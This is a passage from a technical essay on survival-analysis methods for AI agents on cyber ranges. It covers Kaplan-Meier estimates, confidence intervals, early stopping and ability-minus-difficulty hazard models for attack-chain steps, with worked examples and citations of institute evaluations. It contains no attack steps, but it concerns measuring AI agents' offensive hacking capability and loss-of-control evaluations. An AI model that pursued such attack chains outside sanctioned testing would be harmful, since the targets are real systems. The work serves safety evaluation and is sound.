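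The longer an agent goes without improving, the less likely it is to make progress. Zheng and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same task at the same point in time. Each doubling of the time since the last improvement multiplied the odds of another improvement in the next short interval by 0.92 on AutoLab and by 0.74 on FrontierSWE, a software-engineering benchmark. The declines are gradual, so no particular waiting time marks when an agent can no longer succeed. Evaluators should choose the waiting-time threshold before they see the results, and show how the estimate changes with a shorter and a longer one.

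Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach. When an agent stopped before using its 100 million tokens, they resumed the session. This shows what an agent can do if someone keeps it working, but it removes the information about when the agent would have stopped by itself.

### What evaluators need to record

For each run, the calculations in this section require:

- the total tokens used when the agent passed each step, with cached input, new input and output counted separately
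- the time and cost at the same points, if the evaluators want to apply limits on those as well
- the tokens used when the run ended, and the last step passed
- the reason for the ending, such as completion, the agent's own decision, the budget, a stall rule or a technical fault
- the budget, how the evaluators chose it and whether the agent could see it
- any point at which the evaluators resumed or extended the run

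The number of tokens an agent uses between two steps only partly reflects the later step's difficulty. An agent may explore the network thoroughly at step 3 and then pass steps 4 to 6 quickly because it already has what it needs. The token totals are still correct, but a model that treats each step separately would overestimate the difficulty of step 3 and underestimate that of steps 4 to 6.

Published results often omit the limits on runs. AISI's researchers examined 61 sources that reported results on the benchmarks in their study, including papers, developers' reports and leaderboards. They found no stated token limit in 69% of them, no time limit in 77% and no number of runs per task in 56%. Without knowing the limits, a reader can't tell whether a model failed a task or ran out of budget while still working on it.

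## Estimating the survival curve with the Kaplan-Meier method

When a token budget cuts some runs short, the share of runs that finish gives the chance of finishing within that budget. The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the chance of finishing if the budget had not cut any runs short. It calculates a pass rate for each step, using only the runs whose outcome at that step is known, and multiplies these rates.

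Kaplan and Meier described the method in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958) for medical follow-up and for life tests on equipment such as vacuum tubes. In their first example, researchers test 100 items for two years and 1,000 others for one year. After the first year, 30 of the 100 and 250 of the 1,000 have survived, which is 280 of 1,100, or 25.5%. Only the smaller group is tested for a second year, and 15 of its 30 survivors, or 50%, last until the end. The estimated chance of surviving both years is therefore 0.255 × 0.50 = 0.127.

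The larger group improves the estimate for the first year but doesn't affect the estimate for the second. Dropping the 250 items that were still working when their test stopped would leave 15 survivors among 850 items, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result". AISI's runs of Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones have the same structure, because only some went beyond 10 million tokens.

### Agent A, step by step

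Let r(i) be the number of runs in the risk set of step i, and d(i) the number of those runs that ended there. The estimate is

S(j) = (1 − d(1)/r(1)) × (1 − d(2)/r(2)) × … × (1 − d(j)/r(j))

If no run is censored, this is just the share of runs that passed j steps.

In the earlier eight-step example, the budget cut off two of Agent A's runs, run 5 during step 4 and run 6 during step 6. The calculation treats stalling and giving up as endings. It leaves each cut-off run out of the risk set for the step in progress when the budget ran out.

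| Step | Runs that attempted it | Cut off by budget | Risk set | Ended | Pass rate | S(j) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5/8 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.28 |

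The estimated chance of completing the chain is 0.28, compared with a raw completion rate of 0.20. The difference comes from the two cut-off runs, which the method assumes had the same chance of finishing as other runs that attempted the same step. That chance is an estimated 31% for a run that attempts step 4 (0.28/0.90) and 50% for a run that attempts step 6 (0.28/0.56). Adding these to the two runs that finished gives 2 + 0.31 + 0.50 = 2.81 complete runs out of ten. The encyclopedia article *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* calls this property self-consistency.

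Without a budget, between two and four of these ten runs would have been completed, so 0.28 is a guess within a range of 0.20 to 0.40. The guess is too high if the runs that used up their tokens were already doing badly. Kaplan and Meier assume that the time at which an item is lost from observation is unrelated to how long it would have lived, and warn that this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny".

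The method also can't estimate survival at steps beyond the last known outcome. If the budget had cut off all three runs that reached step 7, the chance of finishing could have been anywhere from 0 to 0.42.

### Runs cut off during a step

Some analysts keep a cut-off run in the risk set of the step it was attempting, which has the same effect as counting the step as passed. Another option is to count the run as half a run. For agent A, the three treatments give these results:

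| Treatment of a run cut off during a step | Pass rate, step 4 | Pass rate, step 6 | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the risk set | 5/8 | 3/4 | 0.28 |
| Counted as half a run | 5.5/8.5 | 3.5/4.5 | 0.30 |
| Kept in the risk set | 6/9 | 4/5 | 0.32 |

Keeping the run in the risk set follows Kaplan and Meier's rule that deaths come before losses when both have the same recorded time. The rule suits a study in which researchers examine a group, count the deaths and then lose contact with some of the survivors. But Kaplan and Meier add that if an item could have died unseen after its last examination, it was effectively lost just after that examination. On an attack chain, the last examination is the last step passed. Run 5 passed step 3 and was not observed after that, so it belongs in the risk set for step 3 but not for step 4.

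An analyst can easily get the third result by accident. If the analyst enters the number of completed steps as the survival time of every run, runs 2 to 5 all have a time of 3. Standard software then counts the deaths before the censored runs and returns 0.32. To get 0.28, the analyst should enter a failed run at the step where it failed (4 for run 2), a cut-off run as censored at the last step it passed (3 for run 5), and a complete run as censored at step 8.

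### How wide the intervals are

The usual measure of uncertainty for the curve is Greenwood's formula, from a 1926 report on cancer:

variance of S(j) = S(j)² × sum over i up to j of d(i) / (r(i) × (r(i) − d(i)))

For agent A, steps 3, 4, 6 and 7 contribute 0.011, 0.075, 0.083 and 0.167 to the sum, which comes to 0.336. The standard error of the completion estimate is the square root of the variance, 0.28 × √0.336 = 0.16. Step 7 contributes half of the sum because its risk set had only three runs.

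Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.60, which includes impossible values. *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* recommends a transformed interval that stays between 0 and 1 and works for quite small samples:

S(j) raised to the power exp(± 1.96 × standard error / (S(j) × ln S(j)))

For agent A this runs from 0.04 to 0.60. After ten runs, the agent might finish almost never or more often than not.

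Published completion rates are just as uncertain. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs, and with no censoring, the same formula gives an interval of 7% to 58%. According to AISI, the newer checkpoint finished six of ten, which gives an interval of 25% to 83%.

Even these intervals can be too narrow, because Greenwood's formula adds nothing to the variance for a step that every run passed. Both of agent A's runs at step 8 passed, but two runs would both pass 49% of the time if the true pass rate were 70%. The formula also fails for agent B, because it divides by r − d, which is zero at step 6, where all six runs that attempted the step ended.

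### Comparing two agents

The restricted mean is the area under the survival curve up to a chosen limit. Medical researchers use it because their studies usually end before every patient has died, so they can't estimate an ordinary mean. In a trial of liver patients described in *Kaplan–Meier Estimator*, nobody was followed for more than 13 years, but the researchers could estimate that patients lived an average of 4.7 years out of the first ten.

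The last step of an attack chain is a natural limit for the restricted mean. Agent A's restricted mean is the sum of the S(j) column, 5.0 steps, compared with an ordinary mean of 4.6. Keeping the cut-off runs in the risk set would raise the restricted mean to 5.2. The variance is the sum of Greenwood's terms, each multiplied by the square of the area under the curve from that step onwards, S(i) + … + S(n). This gives agent A a standard error of 0.75 steps.

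Agent B had no censored runs, so its restricted mean is still 4.6, with a standard error of 0.15. Agent A's restricted mean is 0.4 steps higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.1 to 1.9, so we can't tell from the restricted means which agent gets further.

The log-rank test compares whole curves. At each step, it pools the two risk sets and calculates how many endings each agent would be expected to have if both had the same hazard. At step 4, for example, the combined risk set has 18 runs, eight of them A's, and three of the 18 ended, so A's expected number of endings is 3 × 8/18 = 1.33.

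| Step | A: risk set | A: ended | B: risk set | B: ended | A: expected endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2.80 |
| Total | | 5 | | 10 | 5.97 |

No B runs reached step 7, so the comparison stops at step 6. If r runs are at risk, r(A) and r(B) of them from each agent, and d runs end, the variance of A's count at that step is

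d × (r(A)/r) × (r(B)/r) × (r − d)/(r − 1)

The variances add up to 2.16. The test statistic is the squared difference between the observed and expected totals divided by this sum, or 0.97²/2.16 = 0.43. Two equally able agents would produce a difference at least this large about half the time (p = 0.51).

The log-rank test shows almost no difference between the agents because their survival curves cross. At steps 3 and 4, four of A's runs ended, compared with 1.8 expected if both agents had the same hazard. At steps 5 and 6, one ended, compared with 4.1 expected. These differences nearly cancel when the test adds them up. The test works best when one agent has the lower hazard throughout, so evaluators should plot both curves before relying on it.

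To learn which agent can finish, evaluators can compare completion rates directly, as long as they choose that comparison before seeing the results. With ten runs per agent, two completions against none is still inconclusive, with p = 0.47 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

### How many runs, and when to stop

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of runs. Evaluators would need about 100 runs to estimate agent A's completion rate to within ten percentage points either way. A full 100-million-token run of Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between completion rates of 30% and 60%, evaluators would need about 42 runs of each model.

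Extra runs also improve some parts of the curve more than others. Three of agent A's ten runs reached step 7, so 100 runs would produce only about 30 attempts at that step.

Adding runs until the result looks clear can distort the estimate. Suppose an agent completes 10% of its runs and the evaluators stop at the first complete one. The estimate is 100% if the first run succeeds, 50% if the agent first succeeds on the second run, and so on. The average estimate over many such evaluations is 26%. Repeating a log-rank test after every few runs and stopping when it becomes significant causes a similar problem, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive.

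In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) instead proposes stopping when the estimate is precise. Optstop, a free AISI tool that works with the institute's evaluation software, Inspect, is based on this idea. As results come in, it calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability, given the data and the statistical model. It stops when the interval is narrower than a target, or when more data no longer narrows it noticeably. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so that it doesn't stop just before a rare success.

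Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, most with 200 questions or writing tasks repeated ten times each. The tool would have cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials while changing the scores by an average of 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale.

Stopping early saves far fewer runs on a cyber range, which is a single task with perhaps ten repetitions. The tests used a target width of 0.05 for a 97% interval. For an agent that finishes 30% of the time, reaching that width would take about 1,600 runs, and even a width of 0.2 would take about 100. The precision rule would therefore never stop a ten-run evaluation of such an agent. The second rule might stop it once the interval is no longer narrowing noticeably, but the interval could still be very wide. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that smaller evaluations may save fewer trials, but notes that cutting even a few can matter when each one is long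 and expensive.

Pilditch found that continuous scores allowed earlier stopping than pass-or-fail scores, and recommends them where the task permits. On a range, the obvious continuous score is the share of steps completed. Using it to decide when to stop could end the evaluation while the chance of finishing is still very uncertain, because the average number of steps completed becomes precise long before the completion rate does.

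The intervals also call for caution because, in one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Evaluators can try optstop in "shadow mode", which records when it would have stopped but lets every planned run go ahead.

### Language-model agents in a waiting task

Two studies have fitted Kaplan-Meier curves to the behavior of language-model agents in a version of the Stanford marshmallow experiment. In each simulated minute, an agent could take one marshmallow, which counted as the event and ended the run, or keep waiting to get two at the end of 20 minutes.

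*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tested that model and seven others. Both studies used 64 combinations of conditions, varying whether agents could see each other's choices, what age and appetite the prompt gave them, and whether they had to ask themselves questions before deciding.

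| | One model | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 19,200 | 84,540 |
| Took the marshmallow at the first decision | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| Waited to the end | 75.9% | 82.4% |
| Restricted mean (steps) | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Odds ratio: isolated vs seeing other agents | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Odds ratio: required vs optional questions | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| Odds ratio: child vs adult persona | 66 | 8.7 |

The odds ratios come from regressions on the step-by-step records. A value above 1 means the first condition made an agent more likely to take the marshmallow in any given minute. In the first study, agents held out better when they couldn't see the others. This effect disappeared in the larger study, so it may be specific to one model.

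The curves showed differences in timing that a completion rate would not show. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly constant hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost many runs at the start and few afterwards, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second rise in the hazard late in the task.

Both papers report a median time to taking the marshmallow, but most runs never took it, so the survival curve never falls to one half and has no median. The eight-model study publishes a restricted mean of 16.47 steps, which probably covers only 19 steps. Over 20 steps, the runs that waited to the end would alone contribute 0.8245 × 20 = 16.49 steps, more than the published figure.

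The confidence intervals around the curves in the one-model study may also be too narrow. Manakina and colleagues calculated them with Greenwood's formula, which assumes independent runs, but they ran agents in groups of six, and in half of the conditions agents could see what the others chose. For the restricted mean, they accounted for this by resampling whole groups.

These studies don't test how well the Kaplan-Meier method handles censoring, because runs were censored only at the end of the task. The curve was therefore the share of agents still waiting at each point. The agents also faced the same choice every minute, whereas each step of an attack chain is a different problem.

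### Cyber-range results

As of December 2026, no survival analysis of cyber-range runs appears to have been published. AISI's charts give only averages and ranges of results, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reuses five runs per model on The Last Ones to report average score against tokens. *RangeFactory* (2026), a system for building cyber ranges, repeats runs interrupted by technical faults but counts a run that reaches its limit of 300 turns or one hour as a failure. It also makes only one run for each combination of model, range and condition, which is too few to estimate a survival curve for any one range.

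Outsiders usually can't do the analysis themselves either. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 102 safety evaluations of AI agents. The published results of 79 did not separate runs that exhausted their budget from runs that failed, and only 26 released any of their step-by-step records.

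## Modelling the difficulty of each step and the ability of each agent

The Kaplan-Meier method estimates each agent's pass rate at each step separately. With ten runs per agent, many of these estimates come from only a few attempts, and none shows whether a run ended because the step was hard or because the agent was weak. A regression model uses the runs of all agents together to estimate a difficulty for each step and an ability for each agent, and calculates the hazard from the two.

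### From runs to rows

The model needs a table with one row for every step that a run attempted and whose outcome is known. Each row gives the agent, the run, the step and whether the run ended there (1) or passed (0). In the eight-step example, agent A's run 1 stalled at step 3, and the token budget cut off its run 5 during step 4. They produce these rows:

| Agent | Run | Step | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
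| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Run 5 has no row for step 4, because nobody knows whether it would have passed that step. Agent A's ten runs produce 52 rows with six endings, and agent B's produce 56 rows with ten endings. Each agent's row count is the sum of the sizes of its risk sets.

The usual way to fit a model is to choose the hazards that make the observed results most probable. The probability of run 1's result is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × h(3). For run 5 it is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)). Each row supplies one factor, which is h if the run ended there and 1 − h if it passed. With y for the last column of the table, the probability of all the results is

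likelihood = product over all rows of h^y × (1 − h)^(1 − y)

This is also the likelihood of 108 separate yes-or-no outcomes, each with its own probability. Logistic regression, the standard method for such outcomes, maximises the same expression, so any statistics program that can fit a logistic regression can fit this survival model.

Cox (1972) proposed a discrete-time model, which a note from McGill University shows is equivalent to a logistic regression. According to course notes from the University of Notre Dame, Allison (1982) pointed out that ordinary regression software is sometimes enough for discrete-time data. Singer and Willett (1993) derived the estimates in full and applied them to the careers of 3,941 special-education teachers.

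Regression normally requires independent observations, but here several rows come from the same run. *The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends*, a 2020 study of responses to web surveys, explains that because the hazards are conditional, the rows only need to be independent given the predictors and the fact that the run reached that step. This condition fails if runs by the same agent differ in ways that the table doesn't record. Statisticians call these unrecorded differences frailty.

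### Ability minus difficulty

The basic model is

log(h / (1 − h)) = difficulty of step j − ability of agent a

The left-hand side is the logit of the hazard, the logarithm of the odds that the run ends at the step. If ability equals difficulty, the hazard is 50%. One more unit of ability divides the odds by about 2.7, which reduces a hazard of 50% to 27% and one of 10% to 4%. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves every hazard unchanged, so analysts fix one value, for example agent B's ability at zero.

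The next table compares the results of agents A and B with the hazards from the fitted model.

| Step | A: ended / risk set | B: ended / risk set | A: fitted hazard | B: fitted hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 0/10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 3/8 | 0/10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0/5 | 4/10 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 1/4 | 6/6 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 1/3 | – | 0.33 | 0.45 |
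| 8 | 0/2 | – | 0 | 0 |

A's estimated ability is 0.49 higher than B's, so A's odds of ending at any given step are 0.61 times B's. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.15 to 2.5, so, as with the log-rank test, we can't tell from these runs which agent is better overall. Only steps 3 to 6 contribute to the comparison, because no run ended at step 1 or 2 and B never reached step 7 or 8.

The model fits the data poorly. At step 4, three of A's eight runs ended and none of B's ten did, but the fitted hazard is higher for B. The model estimates A's chance of completing the chain at 0.16, compared with the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 0.28, and B's chance at 0.08, although B never passed step 6. These errors arise because the model assumes that A is better than B by the same amount at every step. Evaluators can test this assumption.

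An alternative to the logit is the complementary log-log form:

log(−log(1 − h)) = difficulty of step j − ability of agent a

In this version, A's pass rate at a step is B's pass rate raised to a power c, where c = e^(−(ability of A − ability of B)). Since c is the same at every step, multiplying the pass rates gives the same relation for the whole survival function:

S(j) for agent A = (S(j) for agent B)^c

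Suppose the true rate at which Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones is 30% for the older checkpoint and 60% for the newer one. Then c is 0.42, because 0.3^0.42 = 0.6. If the older checkpoint passes a step 80% of the time, the newer one passes it 91% of the time.

With the complementary log-log form, the ability difference doesn't depend on how finely the designers divide the chain. If they split a step in two and the power relation holds for both halves, it also holds for the original step with the same c. This isn't exactly true of the logit form. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* also cites a 1978 result by Prentice and Gloeckler that the complementary log-log coefficients are those of the continuous-time proportional-hazards model, the most common regression model in medical survival studies.

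The choice between the two forms matters little when hazards are small, because they then give very similar models (*Differentially Private Regression for Discrete-Time Survival Analysis*, 2017). They differ more at steps like step 6, where most runs end.

### The same model in educational testing

Reversing the signs turns the logit formula into a model of passing:

log((1 − h) / h) = ability of agent a − difficulty of step j

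Georg Rasch introduced this model in 1960 for tests in which a person answers a set of questions. Wright (1993), in *Discrete-time Survival Analysis*, pointed out that Singer and Willett had fitted a Rasch model to their data on teachers. In that model, each year of teaching was like a question with its own difficulty, and all the teachers had the same ability.

An agent that fails one step of a chain cannot attempt the next, whereas a student who fails question 3 of an ordinary exam can still answer question 4. The item response model for consecutive steps is the sequential model, which Tutz published in 1990. Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, illustrates it with the problem (√49 − 9)³, where a student has to find the square root, then subtract, then cube the result. The subtraction is easier than the square root, even though only students who have found the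 root can attempt it. A step's difficulty in this model therefore describes the step only for those who have reached it, and it can fall as well as rise along the chain.

The graded response model, another model for ordered results, applies the ability-minus-difficulty formula to S(j) instead of to each step's pass rate. Its difficulties can never fall from one step to the next, because passing six steps can't be more likely than passing five. This makes the model less useful for finding the step that stops agents.

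Researchers already use Rasch models for separate security tasks. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive work, fitted one to 250 tasks that every agent attempted four times. The estimated difficulty of 66 tasks was above the strongest agent's ability, so the model predicts that this agent will fail each of them more than half the time. Ranking the agents by ability gave the same order as ranking them by average success rate, because every agent attempted every task equally often. The two rankings can differ on a chain of steps, because agents that get further also attempt more of the late steps, and the model accounts for the difficulty of those steps when estimating ability.

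### Steps that every run passes or fails

Agent B failed all six of its attempts at step 6. If the model gives each agent its own hazard at each step, the best-fitting hazard for B at step 6 is 1, and its logit is infinite. Software usually stops at a large finite value and reports a very large standard error. In the ability-minus-difficulty model, the logit of B's hazard at step 6 stays finite because three of A's four runs passed that step. But the estimated difficulties of steps 1, 2 and 8 are minus infinity because no run by either agent ended there.

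When a long chain has more steps than there are unfinished runs, there must be some steps where no run ends. In AISI's April test of The Last Ones, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 made 20 runs between them, and 17 did not finish. Those 17 runs ended at no more than 17 of the 32 steps, so no run ended at the other 15 or more.

The simplest remedy is to penalise extreme estimates when fitting the model. David Firth's penalty, a common choice, has the same effect here as adding half an ending and half a pass to the data, so B's hazard at step 6 becomes 6.5/7, or 0.93.

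A prior distribution serves the same purpose. It represents how plausible each value was before the runs, and the analyst combines it with the likelihood. *Extending the Discrete-Time Hazard Model*, an online reworking of a textbook chapter by Singer and Willett, gives every coefficient a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. The estimates below are the most probable values under each prior.

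| Treatment of B's six failures at step 6 | Estimated hazard |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 |
| Normal prior on the logit, standard deviation 4 | 0.97 |
| Firth's penalty | 0.93 |
| Normal prior on the logit, standard deviation 1 | 0.78 |

The wider prior is less neutral than it may look, because it gives a 46% probability to hazards below 5% or above 95%, compared with less than 1% under the narrower prior. Six attempts are too few to outweigh that difference, so evaluators should report the prior they used and how the results change under another one.

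Modelling groups together can also reduce the problem. *Extending the Discrete-Time Hazard Model* includes an example on the age at first arrest of 1,553 young people in four groups. In some groups nobody was arrested at certain ages, and modelling each group separately gave estimated hazards as low as 0.04% at those ages. A single model of all four groups, with one shared baseline for each age, did not give such extreme values. Combining data from several agents on the same chain helps in the same way, if the agents find similar steps difficult.

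### Partial pooling

Instead of choosing a fixed prior for each step, analysts can estimate how much the steps differ. A hierarchical model treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution:

difficulty of step j ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Here μ is the average difficulty and σ is the spread. If σ is zero, every step has the same difficulty. If σ is very large, each step's estimate depends only on its own rows. For values in between, the model uses partial pooling, which moves each estimate towards the average, and furthest for steps with few rows.

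A simpler calculation shows the effect. Agent A's runs ended in 6 of its 52 rows, an average hazard of 0.115. If the analyst adds four imaginary attempts with this hazard to each step, the hazard at step 4, which has eight real attempts, falls from 0.38 to 0.29. The hazard at step 7, which has only three, falls further, from 0.33 to 0.21. The hazard at step 8 rises from 0 to 0.08.

Pooling also changes the estimated chance of completing the chain, which is 0.28 without pooling, 0.34 with the four imaginary attempts, and 0.375 if every step has the average hazard. A hierarchical model estimates how much to pool from the results, but eight steps with six endings provide little information about σ, so the prior on σ strongly influences the amount of pooling.

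AISI uses hierarchical models for other evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's free software for fitting them and recommends it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average mostly reflects the reasoning questions because there are more of them. The hierarchical model estimated success rates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, and put overall performance midway between them.

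The priors from that example are a poor choice for an attack chain. The prior for σ, the spread between the two domains, was a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1, which puts 95% of its probability below 0.2. The thousands of answers in that example could easily override this prior. In an attack chain with a σ of 0.2 and an average hazard of 10%, about two-thirds of the steps would have hazards between 8% and 12%. With only ten runs, the model would pull the estimated hazard of a step that stops most runs most of the way back to the average.

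Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two models as performing equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule can be badly misleading when there are few runs. An agent that completes three of ten runs has an interval of roughly 7% to 58%. A second agent that completes 300 of 1,000 runs would have an interval of about 27% to 33%, which lies inside the first, but the first agent's true rate could still be 10% or 50%. It is safer to calculate an interval for the difference between the two rates and check whether it excludes any difference large enough to matter.

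The method has worked on agent tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a summary of the paper, reports that it handled tasks that models always or never solved in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared it with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical model's estimate of the effect of extra reasoning shifted a quarter as much as the bootstrap's. But a strong prior also keeps an estimate stable when the estimate is wrong, so this stability doesn't show that the hierarchical model is more accurate.

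### Adding predictors

Another way to reduce the data needed is to model the difficulties of the steps with a few parameters instead of estimating each one separately. *Extending the Discrete-Time Hazard Model* says that a separate estimate for each period may be a poor choice when there are many periods, when hazards are near zero in some of them, or when risk sets are small. A 32-step chain meets all three conditions. In an example with 260 academics followed for up to nine years, a quadratic curve with three parameters predicted about as well as nine separate estimates.

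A smooth curve makes sense for years, since an academic's sixth year is much like the fifth. Step 6 of an attack may have nothing in common with step 5. It is more sensible to relate difficulty to what the step requires, for example

difficulty of step j = a + b × log(human time for step j) + u(j)

where u(j) is whatever the human time doesn't explain, and partial pooling keeps it small unless the results show otherwise. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent results from many benchmarks, supports a relation of this form. Across 158 tasks, difficulty and the logarithm of human time followed a straight line with a slope of 0.80 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.90). These were whole tasks, though, and a step may depend on findings from much earlier in the chain. Evaluators would also need a time for each step, whereas AISI's estimate for The Last Ones covers the entire attack.

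The type of skill a step requires can also be a predictor. Evaluators can estimate a separate ability for each agent on each type, with partial pooling towards the agent's overall ability. They should check that the types are spread along the chain, because if all the steps of one type come at the end, the model can't separate a lack of that skill from trouble with long tasks.

Human time, skill type and the token budget are fixed before a run begins, so the agent can't affect them. The number of tokens already spent, which takes a new value in each row of the table, is partly a result of the agent's ability.

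Suppose that runs reaching a step early have a hazard of 10% there, while runs reaching it late, with a longer and more cluttered record, have a hazard of 30%. A fast agent arrives early in 80% of its runs and a slow agent in 20%, so their hazards at the step are 14% and 26%. A model that includes the tokens used will show no difference in ability at this step, because the two agents have the same hazard when they arrive at the same point. This is correct for comparing agents that have used the same number of tokens, but it removes a real advantage of the fast agent when comparing what the agents can achieve in a full run.

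Evaluators should also use the token total from the start of each step as the predictor. If they record it at the end, a run that stalls at step 6 will show a high total because it stalled. Singer and Willett warn about predictors like this, whose value depends on whether the event has happened, and call the problem state dependence. Even the total at the start of a step may reflect how badly the run was already going, so its coefficient doesn't measure the effect of forcing the agent to use fewer tokens.

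### Testing for the same lead at every step

The basic model assumes that one agent's lead, on the logit scale, is the same at every step. An agent-by-step interaction removes this assumption:

log(h / (1 − h)) = difficulty of step j − ability of agent a − extra ability of agent a at step j

If the last term is unrestricted, the model has a separate hazard for each combination of agent and step, and its estimates match the Kaplan-Meier pass rates. Analysts test the assumption by comparing this model with the simpler one.

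There is strong evidence that agent A's lead over agent B varied from step to step. Across both agents, 1, 3, 4 and 7 runs ended at steps 3, 4, 5 and 6 respectively. Five of these runs were A's. At least one of the five had to end at step 6, because seven runs ended there and only six were B's. The other four ended at steps 3 and 4, as early as they could. If A's lead were the same at every step, the probability of a pattern this extreme would be 0.0008. The log-rank test didn't detect this variation.

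I made the two agents as different as possible, so evaluators would rarely see such a clear result. An interaction between agent and step also needs 31 extra parameters for each additional agent when there are 32 steps. A simpler test lets an agent's lead grow or shrink steadily along the chain, which needs only one. *Extending the Discrete-Time Hazard Model* fits a model of this kind to 3,790 students who could stop taking mathematics in any of five terms. Women's odds of stopping were 26% higher than men's in the first term and about twice as high in the fifth. But the model with a growing difference predicted only slightly better than one with a constant difference, by 2.4 points with a standard error of 2.6. Ten runs per agent will often be too few to tell whether the lead changes along the chain.

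Even this single extra parameter has no finite estimate for agents A and B, because A's runs couldn't have ended any earlier. Partial pooling helps here too. If the extra abilities come from a normal distribution centred on zero, an agent can be unusually good or bad at a step, but it takes several rows of data to move the estimates far from the basic model.

Agents seem to have strengths at particular tasks. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek fitted Rasch models to a mathematics competition and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The results varied much more than the basic model allows. Allowing for this extra variation in the model barely changed the ranking of agents, but it showed that the usual methods substantially understate the uncertainty. One likely source of the extra variation is that a single ability can't describe how an agent does on every task.

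Wright objects to adding terms whenever they improve the fit, calling the practice "disastrous" because a unit of ability then no longer means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Wright instead recommends looking for groups within which the simple model holds and comparing the estimates across groups. Evaluators can use both approaches for a cyber range. If the interaction is large, they shouldn't publish a single ability for each agent, and separate abilities for groups of steps would be more informative. But they should keep the interaction when estimating who can finish, because without it the model gives B an 8% chance based on A's success at step 6.

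### Late steps, selected runs and other routes

Only agents that reach a step provide information about its difficulty. In the example, the estimates for steps 7 and 8 come from three and two attempts respectively, all by agent A. B never reached step 7, so the model's estimate of 0.45 for B's hazard there is A's hazard adjusted for the difference in ability at earlier steps. *Messier* similarly warns that abilities estimated from benchmarks are comparable only if the models have enough tasks in common.

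Runs that reach a late step are a selected group. The ability term accounts for stronger agents getting further, but not for differences in luck between runs of the same agent. A run may reach step 7 because it found useful information early on, which also makes step 7 easier. The estimated difficulty then describes step 7 for runs that were going well, and would be too low for a run started at step 7 without that information.

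Evaluators can get more attempts at late steps by starting some runs partway along the chain. Stata's *Discrete-time survival analysis* advises dropping all periods before a subject enters the study, so a run that starts at step 6 has rows in the table only from step 6 onwards. The manual warns that dropping the earlier periods gives incorrect estimates in models with frailty, which need a different likelihood.

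Finally, the table assumes that agents take the steps in order. If an agent finds another route from step 3 to step 6, it should have no rows for steps 4 and 5, because recording them as passes would make those steps look easier than they are. Without those rows, the difficulty estimates may still be reasonable, but multiplying the pass rates no longer gives the chance of completing the chain, because some runs skip steps.

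If agents often work on several steps at once, evaluators may not be able to tell which step an agent was attempting when its run ended. They can then use larger units, such as AISI's nine milestones in The Last Ones. The order of the steps within each milestone doesn't affect a model of milestones. Such a model also has fewer difficulties to estimate from the same number of endings, but it shows less precisely where runs stop. If agents can bypass whole milestones, the model needs a separate set of pass rates for each route.

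## When runs can end for several reasons

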